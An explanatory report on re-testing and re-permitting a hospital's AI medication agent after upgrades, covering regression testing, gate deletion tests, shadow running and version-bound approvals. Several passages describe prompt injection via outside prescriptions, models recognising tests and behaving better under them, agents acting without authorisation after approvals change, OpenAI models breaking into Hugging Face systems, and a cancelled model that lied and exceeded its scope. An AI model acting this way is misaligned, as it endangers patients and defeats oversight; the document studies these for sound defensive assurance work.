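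Scores can still drift down with this remedy. If a version passes a full re-test with a score 0.5 points lower and becomes the new standard, the decline continues, only more slowly. The hospital can prevent this by also setting a fixed minimum score for every version, such as 98% correct.

The hospital also needs drafts from the fully tested version to compare with those from later versions. Once the provider retires the tested model, nobody can run it on new cases, so staff should save its drafts on a large set of cases while they still have access, including cases they have no immediate plan to use.

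## What to re-test, and how much

The hospital's new model and its outside-prescription tool each require a re-test. Repeating every old test would take a long time, so staff first do an impact analysis, in which they work out what each change could affect.

### Which claims does the change affect?

Staff list the claims that supported permitting the old version. For each claim, they note the evidence and the components that evidence depends on. This is much quicker if they already keep a register like the one R-BED proposes. They then mark the claims that either change could affect.

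| Claim behind the old permission | Affected by the new model? | Affected by the new tool? | What staff do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dose rule does its arithmetic correctly | No | No | Keep the old result |
| The pharmacy receives exactly the order the gate released | No | No | Keep the old result |
| At least 98% of ordinary drafts are correct | Yes | Yes | Re-test |
| The gate misses no more than 10% of wrong orders | Yes | Yes | Re-test with the new version's own mistakes |
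| The agent can't change patient records | Yes | No | Remove the account's permission to do so |
| The agent reads only records written by the hospital's staff | No | Yes | Write new tests |
| Pharmacists have time to review every order the gate stops | Yes | Yes | Count the stopped orders during shadow running |

The new tool makes one of these claims false, because the agent now reads text that outsiders wrote. It may also affect claims unrelated to prescriptions, because an instruction hidden in an outside record could change how the agent behaves for the rest of its task. Staff should therefore consider what a changed component passes on to other components, and treat a claim as affected if nobody can tell whether it is.

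Because the hospital made both changes in the same week, a worse result wouldn't show which one to undo. Staff can avoid this by testing the new model with the old tools, the old model with the new tool, and then both changes together. The combined test is still necessary because changes that look harmless separately can do damage together, as they did in OpenAI's GPT-4o update.

### Old cases, then new ones

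The regression set comes first because it takes few resources to run and can reject a bad version within hours. In *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, Zhou (2026) recommends a fixed set that covers the system's main tasks and its earlier failures. The framework draws on experience with an AI assistant in clinical research software. Staff run the set whenever the model, the prompt templates, the document retrieval method or a large part of the documents changes. They check whether each answer meets stated requirements, since two good answers can differ in wording. At the hospital, a draft would pass if it had the right patient, drug, dose and time, however the agent explained it.

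*AI Assurance* warns that an agent may reach the right answer by a faulty method and then fail on a similar task. The hospital's agent might copy yesterday's dose into its draft without opening today's kidney result. The dose would still be right on most days, so the test should also check the log to confirm that the agent opened the result.

Agents also vary from run to run. Wang and Qi (2026), in *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, measured this at Uniphore, a company whose platform revises customers' agents automatically. When they ran an unchanged agent twice on the 50 airline tasks of tau2-bench, 8% of the tasks changed between pass and fail. If the hospital's new version gets a particular case wrong one time in ten, a single run will miss the fault 90% of the time. Ten independent runs would reveal it about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

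Staff then write tests for what the new version can do that the old one could not. For the outside-prescription tool, the test cases might include a patient with two conflicting prescriptions, a prescription for someone else with the same name, and a record with a hidden instruction to ignore an allergy. For week-long tasks, staff need a case in which a patient's kidneys begin to fail on the third day, because a dose that was safe at the start may become dangerous.

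Zhou also suggests planting invented personal details in the test records and searching the system's output for them. The hospital could put a made-up address in one patient's pharmacy record and check that it never appears on another patient's bedside screen.

Nobody will have thought to write tests for some faults. To find them, testers or another AI model try to make the agent misbehave. They turn the successful attempts into permanent test cases, much as OpenAI did with its own incidents. Zhou notes that a test set that never gains new cases becomes outdated as models and their uses change.

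### Testing the gate by removing what it should judge

A gate can appear to work without checking what it is meant to check. Wang and Qi found this on their own platform, which trains a model on examples from agents' past runs. Before training, an AI judge scores the set of examples from 0 to 1. The judge's instructions were to reward variety and to lower the score if a few tasks supplied most of the examples.

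For sets built from three tasks, the judge returned 0.250 in all 40 runs, whether the most common task supplied a third of the examples or 83% of them. Wang and Qi then deleted every mention of this imbalance from the judge's input, and the score was still 0.250. The gate produced no error message, and people had assumed it worked because it always returned a score.

The same gate did respond to imbalance in sets built from six tasks, with average scores falling from 0.94 to 0.37 as the imbalance grew. Of the 37 configurations that Wang and Qi tried, 9 gave the same score at every level of imbalance. All 9 used the smallest of three judging models, but so did 33 of the 37 overall, so this count doesn't show that the small model caused the constant scores. Better evidence comes from a direct comparison on identical inputs, in which both larger models responded to the imbalance and the small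 one did not.

The hospital can use the same deletion test on the model that reads nurses' notes. Staff take, for example, 40 orders with a note recording a refusal, delete the refusal from copies of the notes, and run the gate on both sets. If the gate stops 38 of the originals and 1 of the copies, it is responding to the refusals. If it stops the same number of each, the refusals are not affecting its decisions. Staff should delete the refusal entirely rather than replace it with "no refusal recorded", because that phrase is also information about consent.

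Wang and Qi advise repeating the test, which took them only 40 calls to the model, after any change to the judge's model, prompt or request format. They also recommend checking that technical settings take effect; three of the settings they relied on did not. In one case, their company's software passed on requests for a fixed answer format but dropped the format without warning. At the hospital, a fault like this could turn a clear "refused" into a sentence the gate can't interpret.

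A gate can pass the deletion test and still be inaccurate. It may stop 38 of 40 orders that should obviously be refused but miss most of the subtle ones. Staff also need to measure its miss rate on wrong orders that the new version produces. If the gate catches all of about 59 such orders, they can say with 95% confidence that it misses no more than 5%, because 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05. The 59 orders have to be different cases, not repeated runs of the same few. In one of Wang and Qi's tests, all four of a judge's wrong approvals came from repeated runs of a single task.

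### Comparing both versions on the same 2,000 cases

The hospital collects those wrong orders by running the new version in the sandbox, where no order can reach the pharmacy. Qin and colleagues deliberately made their sandbox difficult, with noisy data, delays and unavailable tools. The hospital could likewise hold back some laboratory results or make the outside-prescription service fail halfway through a task.

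Suppose staff run both versions on the same 2,000 cases, which include more complicated patients than an ordinary day does. The new version corrects 40 of the old version's errors and makes 24 errors that the old version did not. (All figures in this example are illustrative.)

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 1,916 | 24 |
| Old version wrong | 40 | 20 |

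The old version got 1,940 cases right (97.0%) and the new version got 1,956 right (97.8%), a gain of 0.8 percentage points. Both versions handled the same cases, so neither could score higher just by receiving easier patients. This pairing makes the comparison more precise.

McNemar's test estimates whether chance could explain such a gain. It ignores the 1,936 cases on which both versions were right or both were wrong, because these favour neither version. That leaves 64 cases. If the versions were equally good, each of these would be as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 40 to 24, in either direction, is about 6%. A common shortcut gives

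(40 − 24)² / (40 + 24) = 4,

which corresponds to a probability of about 4.6%. The two results fall on either side of the usual 5% threshold, but they support the same conclusion, that the new version is probably a little better on average.

The hospital may not need it to be better. It may be enough that the new version is not much worse, for instance if the provider is about to withdraw the old model. Staff then choose a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss they would accept. Suppose they choose 0.5 points. They calculate the likely range of the true difference, and the new version passes if the whole range lies above −0.5:

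gain = (40 − 24) / 2,000 = 0.8 points

standard error = √(40 + 24 − (40 − 24)² / 2,000) / 2,000 ≈ 0.4 points

95% interval ≈ 0.8 ± 1.96 × 0.4, or about 0.0 to 1.6 points.

The new version passes, but a smaller test might not have shown this. If staff had run only 200 cases, with 4 errors corrected and 2 new ones, the gain would have been 1.0 point, with an interval from −1.4 to 3.4. They could truthfully report "no significant decline" even though the loss could be almost three times the margin. Staff should choose the margin before they see the results, so that they aren't tempted to pick one that the new version passes.

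An average can also stay almost the same while many individual results change. Wang and Qi tried three changes to an agent's prompt on the 50 airline tasks. Across the three changes, 18 tasks went from fail to pass and 20 from pass to fail, so the average hardly changed. Each change altered the outcome of about one task in six, even after allowing for ordinary variation between runs.

### Why three errors can outweigh forty

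The pharmacists find that 21 of the new version's 24 new errors are minor, such as a vitamin tablet given at the wrong hour. The other 3 are overdoses of a blood thinner that could have caused fatal bleeding. The 40 errors that the new version corrected were all minor.

McNemar's test is of little use for the severe errors alone. The new version made 3 where the old one was right, and the old one made none where the new one was right. If the versions were equally safe, a split this uneven would occur 25% of the time. The hospital would need 6 severe errors against none before that probability fell below 5%. These errors are potentially fatal overdoses, so it makes no sense to wait for three more before taking the first three seriously.

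Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose a better rule for such cases. They put a price on harms that people can reasonably measure in money, such as wasted staff time, and weigh them against a system's benefits. They don't price severe harms, such as a serious clinical error. Each type of severe harm has a fixed limit instead:

probability of severe harm *k* ≤ limit for *k*.

As with the veto on drug orders, only versions within all the limits go on to the comparison of costs and benefits. Abbas and colleagues add that each limit should hold separately for every affected patient group. They tested none of this and acknowledge that setting the limits is a value judgement. They argue that an operator shouldn't set the limits alone, because it benefits from loose ones.

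Suppose the hospital's limit for potentially fatal overdoses on these cases is 1 in 10,000. The new version made 3 in 2,000 cases, or about 1 in 670. Even the low end of the 95% interval, about 1 in 3,200, is over the limit, so the hospital can't release this version to place orders by itself.

The hospital should hold both the old and new versions to this limit, and if both fail, neither should place these orders without a signature. Applying the limit only to new versions could keep a more dangerous old version in use. If the old version had made 5 severe errors on the same cases and the new one had corrected all of them, blocking the upgrade would leave patients worse off.

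A blocked version may need only a small repair. Perhaps all three overdoses occurred because the tool dropped a decimal point when reading outside prescriptions. Staff would correct the tool and then write new cases with decimal doses of other drugs and in other formats. Repeating only the original three cases would show that the tool can now read those three prescriptions, but not that the fault is gone.

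### Shadow running and limited release

After the sandbox tests, staff begin shadow running, in which they compare the two versions' drafts for current patients. If the drafts differ for 3% of the 1,000 daily orders, a pharmacist has 30 pairs a day to judge, preferably without knowing which version wrote each draft. Staff also need to check a sample of the matching drafts, because both versions can make the same mistake.

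Abbas and colleagues suggest a simple measure of how much an update changes a system's decisions:

*D* = the probability that the old and new versions choose different outcomes for the same request.

At the hospital, the outcomes might be placing an order, asking a nurse, escalating to a doctor and doing nothing. Staff can use the measure to see how many decisions to inspect, but a high value doesn't mean that the new version is worse. The measure can't detect a change of dose, since both versions would still have placed an order.

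The best evidence for the value of shadow running comes from the simulated robots of Qin and colleagues. In their scheme, a new skill module has to pass four compatibility checks:

- Interface: the rest of the robot's software can still call the module and understand its output.
- Policy: the existing rules cover everything the module may do, including anything for which it has new permissions.
- Behaviour: the module's success rate, speed, retries, rule violations, anomalies and recoveries stay within what the system expects.
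- Recovery: the robot can still stop the module safely, fall back on another skill or restore the old version.

These checks also apply to the hospital. A new model might write doses in micrograms where the ordering tool expects milligrams (interface), or use the new tool to read records that no privacy rule covers (policy). It might resubmit rejected orders much more often than the old model (behaviour). It might write notes in a format the old model can't read, which would make it hard to switch back to it (recovery).

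Qin and colleagues give an example of a new software version that is unacceptable even though each of its actions is acceptable. A new gripping module squeezes 40% harder and skips an optional alignment step. The force stays under the safety limit, so each grip passes the robot's ordinary checks. But the anomaly rate rises from 5% to 18%, and the procedure for restoring the old module depended on the skipped step.

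In their main experiment, a simulated robot arm had to grasp, align and place objects over 6 rounds of upgrades. The researchers repeated the whole sequence with 15 random seeds to vary the conditions. They compared keeping the original modules, replacing them immediately with each new version, and putting every new version through the staged process. The table gives results from the final round.

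| Strategy | Tasks completed | Unsafe activations | Rule violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the original version | 65.5% | 0% | 10.2% |
| Replace it at once | 72.9% | 60.0% | 28.2% |
| Staged upgrade | 67.4% | 0% | 9.4% |

An unsafe activation is a new version that goes into use and then behaves unsafely. The difference in unsafe activations, 60% versus none, is very unlikely to be chance (p = 0.003). The difference in completed tasks between direct replacement and staged upgrades could be chance (p = 0.094), but 15 runs were too few to rule out a real reduction from staging. If the averages are right, direct replacement gained 7.4 points over the original version and the staged process gained 1.9, about a quarter as much.

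Sandbox tests found 60% of the faults detected in the sandbox and shadow stages, and shadow running found the other 40%. The sandbox missed every case in which a module kept retrying under realistic timing. These percentages are shares of detected faults, so they don't measure how many faults both stages missed. The researchers also recalculated the outcomes with some stages removed, mostly from recordings of the original runs. Unsafe activations rose from 0% to 6.2% without shadow running, to 12.5% without the sandbox, and to 16.7% with only the interface and policy checks.

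These results are encouraging, but Qin and colleagues planted the faults themselves and designed each one to fail at least one of the four checks. Real faults won't always fail one. The shadow stage also ran in a simulator, not on a physical robot. The experiment therefore supports testing in stages, but the hospital can't use it to estimate what share of its faults each stage would find.

Shadow running is especially weak for testing long tasks. If the new version drafts a higher dose on Monday, the patient still receives the old version's dose, and Tuesday's blood test reflects that dose. Staff never see how the new version would handle the results of its own decision. They also can't see whether pharmacists would approve its mistakes out of habit, since nobody has to act on its drafts.

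Only a limited release can test this. The new version might place orders for ten low-risk drugs on one ward while staff review every order. Zhou recommends setting the stopping criteria beforehand. The hospital could stop after any severe error, or after more than 8 wrong orders in the first 400. If the new version's true error rate is 1%, like the old version's, the second rule will stop the trial by chance only about 2% of the time. If the true rate is 3%, it will stop the trial about 85% of the time. (These limits are illustrative.)

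### Faults that a careful re-test can miss

#### Models that recognise tests

A test is a poor guide to real use if the model behaves differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Developers have seen models write in their reasoning that a scenario looks artificial or is probably a test. A model that recognises a test may follow the rules more carefully than it would on the ward. Reviewers can catch some of these cases by reading the model's reasoning, but a model can also recognise a test without writing anything about it.

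Test cases are often easy to recognize as tests. A patient called "Test Patient 14" with a neat record and one obvious trap doesn't look real. Staff can build cases from old records with the identifying details changed, leave in the usual clutter, and include many cases with no trap.

Staff can also compare the agent's behaviour in the sandbox with its behaviour during shadow running, when the patients are real. Qi and colleagues recommend judging agents by their process as well as their results, for example by how often they break a constraint. Staff can calculate such measures without knowing the right dose for every patient. If the agent opens the allergy record in 99% of sandbox cases but only 93% of similar real ones, the sandbox results are probably too favourable. (These figures are illustrative.) This comparison won't expose a model that can also tell shadow running from real control,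 so staff should keep taking the measurements after release.

#### Cases that leak into training

A model may also do well because it has seen the test before. Someone may have published the cases, or the provider may have trained on requests the hospital sent it. The agent's memory may also contain notes from the last re-test. Staff can cause a similar problem if they keep adjusting the prompt until all 500 regression cases pass, because the prompt may then fit those cases better than new patients.

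Abbas and colleagues recommend testing each update on a fixed regression set and on a fresh set of cases that differ from the old ones. The hospital could also write new cases that are as difficult as the old ones. If the new version scored 99% on the old cases and 94% on these new ones, staff should trust the lower figure. The contract should forbid the provider from training on the hospital's cases, and staff should clear any notes the agent made during a test.

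When staff try several versions and keep the one with the best score, that score also tends to overstate the version's quality, because it is partly luck. In an experiment by Wang and Qi, the chosen version scored 20 percentage points higher on the tasks used to choose it than on other tasks. This gap could be chance (one-sided p = 0.08), and it didn't appear when they repeated the experiment with retail tasks. Still, it takes little effort to set aside some cases that staff never use to choose between versions.

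#### Harms too rare to test for

Some harms are so rare that no practical re-test can rule them out. Two weeks of shadow running at 1,000 orders a day gives 14,000 drafts. If pharmacists checked every one and found no lethal error, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the lethal error rate at about 1 in 4,700. Lowering that bound to 1 in a million would take 3 million drafts with no lethal error, or more than eight years, and the provider would have replaced the model several times by then.

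Qi and colleagues list verification for rare events as an unsolved problem in agent safety. For these harms, the hospital needs protection that doesn't depend on how often the model makes mistakes, such as a fixed maximum dose that the pharmacy's own software enforces.

### Spending less on re-tests

A full re-test would take pharmacists about 133 hours if they spent 4 minutes judging each of the 2,000 drafts, and they also have patients to look after.

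The paired comparison can save much of this work. In an illustrative case, pharmacists have already judged the old version's drafts for 2,000 cases, and the new version writes the same order in 1,800 of them. The pharmacists can keep their earlier verdicts for those and judge only the 200 that differ, which takes about 13 hours. They should also recheck some of the 1,800, since an earlier verdict may have been wrong.

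The hospital can also re-test selectively, running only the tests for claims that the change affects. Zhou recommends putting the most effort into functions that could do the most harm. If staff update the dosing table for one antibiotic, they can run every case that involves it, plus a random sample of 100 others. If the update has also broken 3% of the other cases, the sample will include at least one broken case about 95% of the time. If it has broken only 0.1% of them, the chance is about 10%, so selective re-testing is likely to miss rare side effects.

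Selection becomes unsafe when staff can't tell which claims a change affects. Four situations call for a full re-test:

- Someone has replaced or fine-tuned the model. The same weights produce every answer, and fine-tuning on one subject can cause misbehaviour in others.
- The provider has changed something without explaining what.
- The changed component supplies text to the agent, as a new tool or memory does, and the text could influence any later decision.
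- Staff have made many small changes since the last full re-test. Each impact analysis may have been reasonable, but nobody has tested how the changes work together.

The hospital can check its judgement by sometimes running the full set of tests after a selective re-test. If, in 3 of 10 such checks, the full set finds faults that the selection missed, staff don't understand the system well enough to choose which tests to skip, and they should run a broader selection.

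Re-testing is hardest for small hospitals, which may not have enough pharmacists to run a full re-test after a new model. They can share some of the work. One hospital could write test cases about conflicting prescriptions and another could write cases about kidney disease, provided they keep the cases away from the model's developer. But each hospital would still have to do its own shadow running, because no other hospital has the same patients, records and staff.

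## How an upgrade changes what the agent is allowed to do

A re-test is useful only if its result determines what the agent may do. Suppose a hospital finds that the new version of its medication agent sometimes orders overdoses of blood thinners, but the ordering tool accepts any order from the login "medication agent". The new version can keep placing those orders because the hospital gave permission to the login, which didn't change with the upgrade.

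The hospital can avoid this by giving each permission to a specific version of the system and keeping a record like this one:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Permission | Place repeat orders for 40 drugs without a signature |
| Version | Version numbers of the model, prompt, tools, memory settings and gate rules |
| Evidence | 3,000 test orders, the gate's measured miss rate, the regression results |
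| Conditions | A pharmacist is on duty at night; the agent can't change patient records |
| Ends | When the version or a condition changes in a relevant way, or after six months |
| Owner | Chief pharmacist |

The ordering tool compares the running system with this record before it accepts an order, and the permission lapses if they don't match. If staff have only corrected a ward name in the prompt, they can carry on once a named person adds the new prompt's number to the record.

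The tool also has to check the record as a whole, not each fact separately. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes how separate checks can fail. Someone approves a change to version 7 of a support ticket. The ticket moves on to version 8, and someone approves the change again but later withdraws that second approval. The software finds a live approval in the first record and the current ticket version in the second, so it makes the change even though no live approval covers version 8. The hospital's software would make the same mistake if it checked only that some version had permission to order and that the running version had passed some tests. The new version could then place orders because the old version had permission and the new one had passed 500 cases, even though nobody had ever permitted the new version to order.

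### An action for each combination

Three facts largely determine what should happen to a permission: whether the current system passes the existing checks, whether its capability has changed, and whether the permission is high-stakes. If staff don't know whether capability has changed, they should assume it has.

| Checks passed? | Capability changed? | High stakes? | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | Carry on |
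| Yes | No | Yes | Carry on, with monitoring and scheduled re-tests |
| Yes | Yes | No | Keep the permission and watch the first results |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Reduce the permission to drafting and re-test |
| No | No | No | Fix the fault, and switch off the affected function if it is a nuisance |
| No | No | Yes | Withdraw the permission and find out what else has changed |
| No | Yes | No | Return to the old version or fix the new one |
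| No | Yes | Yes | Withdraw the permission and return to the old version if it is still safe |

People are most likely to resist the action in the fourth row, because nothing has visibly gone wrong. The situation in the sixth row can occur because an unchanged agent can start to fail when its surroundings change. If the pharmacy starts stocking tablets of twice the strength, an order for "two tablets" becomes an overdose, and returning to an older version of the agent won't help.

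Staff should apply the table to each permission separately. After the same upgrade, the agent can keep permission to choose between three approved times for a vitamin tablet but lose permission to order blood thinners. In *ClinGuard*, Wu, Nagori and colleagues (2026) propose a similar arrangement for hospitals. An agent earns autonomy for one type of task at a time, and an automatic circuit breaker reduces that autonomy if results get worse. High-risk orders stay drafts until a clinician signs them. The researchers have demonstrated the design on past patient records but not in live care.

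### Approvals that expire

When the hospital reduces a permission, some orders that the gate has already approved may still be waiting at the pharmacy. Shajari's method, Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization, deals with these by linking every approval to the evidence behind it. Evidence supports claims, such as "the gate misses no more than 10% of wrong orders". A policy then turns the supported claims into a set of permitted actions, which can never exceed a ceiling set by whoever delegated the work. A change can pass along this chain:

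system or surroundings → evidence that applies → supported claims → permitted actions → version counter + 1

It can also stop at any point. If a change removes one piece of evidence but the rest still supports the claim, the permitted actions and the counter stay the same.

Every approval records the counter's value at the time. In Shajari's example, a trading agent gets approval for an order while the counter is at 41, and the order joins a queue. New evidence then reduces the agent's trading limit, which moves the counter to 42. The software that sends orders to the market refuses the queued order because its approval is still numbered 41, and the agent has to apply again. Nobody edited the policy, so a system that cancelled approvals only after a policy change would have sent the order.

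The counter also goes up when permissions expand, since it is only a version number. It stays the same when a fact about a single order changes, such as a patient's latest kidney result. Shajari provides a second, optional version number for such facts. *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) makes this compulsory by tying each human approval to the exact versions of the component, rules, context, input and output that the reviewer saw. If any of them changes before the action, the approval is void.

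Shajari's tests were all in simulated trading. They included cases where permissions shrank and recovered as the evidence changed, and cases where the software had to refuse outdated orders. The tests are evidence that the mechanism can be built, but not that it would make a hospital safer, because that would also depend on the quality of the hospital's evidence.

Approvals have failed in this way in real products. Santos-Grueiro examined 17 security advisories for three agent products, all describing flaws that have since been fixed. In 12, the approval didn't cover what the agent did. In the other 5, the approval remained valid after a relevant change, such as a rewritten script or a stricter policy.

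Agents can't be relied on to notice such changes themselves. Santos-Grueiro gave five models 18 tasks in which an approval or another necessary fact could change partway through, and stated the authorisation rule in the prompt. When they weren't notified of the change, all five mostly finished the tasks by doing something unauthorised, even when they could have looked the change up. A timely notice prevented nearly all of these actions by the GPT, Fable and Sonnet models, but fewer by Qwen and Gemma. The hospital should therefore put the check in the pharmacy's system rather than in the agent's prompt. Speed is no obstacle, since Santos-Grueiro's check added less than a millisecond on average to operations that took about 50 milliseconds.

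### A surprise update at the hospital

The hospital had planned to leave the old version in charge while it re-tested the new one. But at 2 a.m. on a Tuesday, weeks early, the developer switches the hospital's account to the new model. (All figures in this example are illustrative.)

| Step | Counter | What the agent may do | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software detects an unknown version | 12 → 13 | Write drafts | Software, under a rule the medication safety committee approved earlier |
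| Staff re-check queued orders | 13 | Write drafts | Night pharmacist |
| Engineers restore the old version | 14 | Old version places orders for the 40 drugs | Chief pharmacist |
| Staff re-test the new version | 14 | Old version places orders; new version's drafts have no effect | Testers report to the committee |
| Limited ordering begins | 15 | New version orders ten low-risk drugs on one ward | Committee, though any pharmacist can stop it |
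| The trial ends | 16 | New version orders some or all of the 40 drugs, or the old version takes over again | Committee |

The software detects the change because every order carries the model's version identifier, and the new identifier matches no permission. It reduces the agent's permission immediately, without testing whether the new model is better, because no committee is available to review the change at two in the morning.

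The pharmacy has 90 approved but unfilled orders. Its system sends them all back because they carry the number 12. Many are probably fine, because the old version wrote them and the evidence about that version still applies. The hospital could exempt such orders if it could prove from its logs which version wrote and checked each one, and if nothing about the patient had changed since. Without that proof, the night pharmacist signs the 20 orders due before six, most urgent first, and leaves the other 70 for the day staff.

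Reducing the agent to drafting is less disruptive than switching it off, because it still writes the orders. But the agent used to place 600 of the hospital's 1,000 daily orders by itself. If each of those now takes two minutes to read and sign, pharmacists will spend a combined 20 more hours a day on approvals. Approval fatigue also becomes more likely, so the hospital shouldn't operate this way for long.

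On Wednesday, the developer restores the hospital's access to the old model. Engineers run the 50 morning cases to confirm that it behaves as it did before. The old evidence applies again, so the chief pharmacist can restore the old permission without a re-test. The counter moves to 14 because returning it to 12 would make any approval from Monday that was still in a queue valid again.

The new version then goes through its re-test and a limited release. The committee that judges the results includes the chief pharmacist, a ward doctor and a patient representative. The developer and the engineers who want the upgrade can present evidence but have no vote. The committee can restore only part of the permission, such as by letting the new version order 37 of the drugs while a pharmacist signs every order for the three blood thinners.

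Anyone on the ward can reduce the agent's permissions, but only the committee can expand them. An unnecessary reduction usually wastes some staff time, whereas an unjustified expansion could kill a patient.

### Orders that outlive the version

If the limited release goes badly, engineers can restore the old version quickly, but this doesn't undo the orders the new version has already placed. Staff have to find those orders and anything that depended on them. For instance, the old version may calculate a dose using a note the new version wrote about a patient's weight.

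Chang (2026), in *TRW*, tested two ways to clean up after decisions based on outdated information. In simulated flood rescues, a boat's route could close after the boat had set off, which also upset the plans for meeting it. One method replanned everything, while the other repaired only the decisions that depended on the mistaken assumption. When the system timed its checks according to the risk of each decision, targeted repair took an average of 0.9 units of work per mission, compared with 6.5 for full replanning. When it checked every ten minutes, targeted repair took 2.4 units and full replanning took 15.9. Both methods left the same number of problems uncorrected.

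Targeted repair was still incomplete at the end of the mission in 10 of 97 cases, and it missed at least one affected decision in 2 of the 58 missions that needed a repair. The hospital should therefore log which orders relied on which notes and results, and have a pharmacist look for affected orders that the log misses. Neither method can undo a dose already given, so the hospital has to stop wrong orders before a nurse acts on them.

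### What it costs to hold actions back

Chang also measured the effect of a "revalidation guard" in simulated missions. Partway through a mission, a new version replaced the program that predicts conditions. The guard blocked high-consequence decisions, such as sending out a rescue boat, until the new version had qualified for them, but it could still allow reversible steps. Chang ran 80 pairs of missions, with the same random conditions in both runs of a pair.

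| Average per mission | Without the guard | With the guard |
|---|---|---|
| High-consequence approvals on an outdated or unqualified version | 3.688 | 0 |
| Actions held or escalated | 0 | 3.688 |
| Added verification cost, in units | 0 | 4.021 |
| Mission completion | 100% | 95% |
| People rescued | 3.45 | 3.28 |

The guard added about 1.1 units of verification cost for each action it held. The drops in completion and rescues each look significant alone, but they could be due to chance after accounting for Chang's ten comparisons. In missions that kept the original predictor, the guard had no measurable downside.

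The guard is designed to forbid these approvals, so the drop to zero confirms only that the software enforced the rule. Missions with the guard rescued slightly fewer people, and the experiment doesn't show that the forbidden actions were dangerous. The replaced part was also a simple predictor, not a language model, so the hospital can't use the result to estimate how many patients a similar guard would protect.

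Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose a stricter rule for banks. When a provider changes the model, the bank suspends the agent immediately and discards its baseline for the agent's normal reasoning. The agent may return only after it passes a complete new validation. A prompt that doesn't match its registered version also leads to suspension. The rule for new models allows no waiver for agents in the two higher of three risk tiers, which depend on a score:

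*R* = 0.6 × (impact × autonomy) + 0.4 × tools

Impact runs from 1 to 10, autonomy from 1 to 5, and the tool score has a maximum of 20. Tier 2 begins at 15.2 and Tier 1, the riskiest, at 28.5. If we apply this to the hospital, the agent might score 10 for impact and 4 for autonomy, since nobody reviews its routine orders. Its tools score 6.5, made up of 0.5 for reading internal records, 1 for reading outside prescriptions and 5 for placing orders that may be irreversible. Its total is

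0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 6.5 = 26.6,

which puts it in Tier 2 and rules out a waiver. An agent that only writes drafts might score 5 for impact, 1 for autonomy and 4 for tools, for a total of 4.6. That is well inside Tier 3, where the ban on waivers doesn't apply. Even under this strict scheme, then, the hospital could argue for reducing the agent to drafting instead of switching it off.

A suspension also can't begin until the change is detected. Narayanan and Nagaraj suggest checking for a new model every hour in Tier 1 but once a day in Tier 2. In a day, the hospital's agent could place 600 orders with an unknown model, so the hospital checks the model identifier on every order.

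When an agent fails its tests, the scheme blocks it and every agent that depends on it, directly or indirectly. In a simulation with 17 agents, one agent's failure blocked 6 others. In a hospital, suspending the medication agent could also stop the agent that prepares patients' discharge papers. The simulation didn't test the rule about new models, so we don't know whether that rule would prevent more harm than it caused.

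### OpenAI's decisions on Astra

In August and September 2026, OpenAI restricted one model, released it with limits and cancelled its successor. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for the first restrictions. One was that OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. The other was preliminary evidence that Astra, a forthcoming model, might reach the "critical" level for cyberattacks in OpenAI's safety framework.

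OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its research environments and expanded monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when it published its statement. These restrictions applied before any customer had the model, because a model can also do damage during training and testing.

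In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages, first to a limited number of organisations and then to paying ChatGPT users. According to Стандарт's *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара*, a Bulgarian news report, Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the critical level, and the released version refuses advanced cyber tasks, such as writing working demonstrations of an attack. OpenAI planned to relax these limits gradually for vetted security specialists. Permissions can therefore depend on the user as well as the version, just as the hospital might let its agent do more for a senior pharmacist than for a new nurse.

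OpenAI then prepared GPT-6.1 Astra for release in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that people expected it to be much better at handling tasks without human help. OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it had dropped the launch. *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, a Romanian report by Mediafax based on Reuters, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model had improved in some ways, such as avoiding tasks less often, but fell short on staying within its authorised scope and telling users what it had done. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive than its predecessor. OpenAI gave no new release date.

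OpenAI in effect applied a veto here, because better performance on tasks didn't make up for failures of scope and honesty. The hospital would likewise need any agent that places orders to stay within its scope and report its actions honestly. Otherwise the agent may order drugs without permission or write summaries that are useless to the pharmacist. The cancellation also caused relatively little disruption for customers, who could go on using GPT-6 Astra. Outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's account of its internal tests, so this is stronger evidence that a developer can stop a release than that its standard was the right one.

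### Three hard cases

#### An urgent security fix

Suppose somebody discovers that text hidden in an outside prescription can make the agent send patients' data to a stranger. The developer fixes this with a new model, but a full re-test takes 14 days. Data may leak if the hospital waits for the re-test, but if it installs the new model right away and keeps the agent's permissions, an untested model will choose doses.

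The hospital can deal with these risks separately by installing the new model at once and limiting the agent to drafting orders. The new model closes the leak, and requiring a pharmacist's signature guards against wrong doses while staff run the re-test. Alternatively, staff could disconnect the tool that reads outside prescriptions. The old version could then keep its permission for orders that don't need the tool, provided no other text from outsiders can reach it.

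Under Narayanan and Nagaraj's proposed rule, installing the fix would take the agent out of service until it passed a full validation. This protects patients from both risks, but it also gives a busy hospital a reason to delay the fix. A better option is an emergency procedure in which the head of IT security and the on-call pharmacist could jointly allow the new version to write drafts for 72 hours. The permission would then end unless the committee renewed it, because a temporary exception without an end date can easily become permanent.

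#### A provider that retires the old version

If the developer withdraws the old model, the hospital cannot go back to it, and the agent can only write drafts until the new version passes its re-test. Over 14 days, this would take about 280 hours of pharmacists' time. If the new version fails, the hospital needs time to repair and re-test it. Staff will then be under great pressure to pass it, although the old model's retirement date is no evidence that the new one is safe.

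The hospital should therefore ask for a contract with enough notice to cover a failed re-test. Two 14-day re-tests with a two-week repair between them take 42 days, so 60 days' notice would leave some room for delay. The hospital could also keep a tested model from a second provider in reserve. Staff also need to practise ordering without the agent, because no contract can guarantee that a provider will stay in business.

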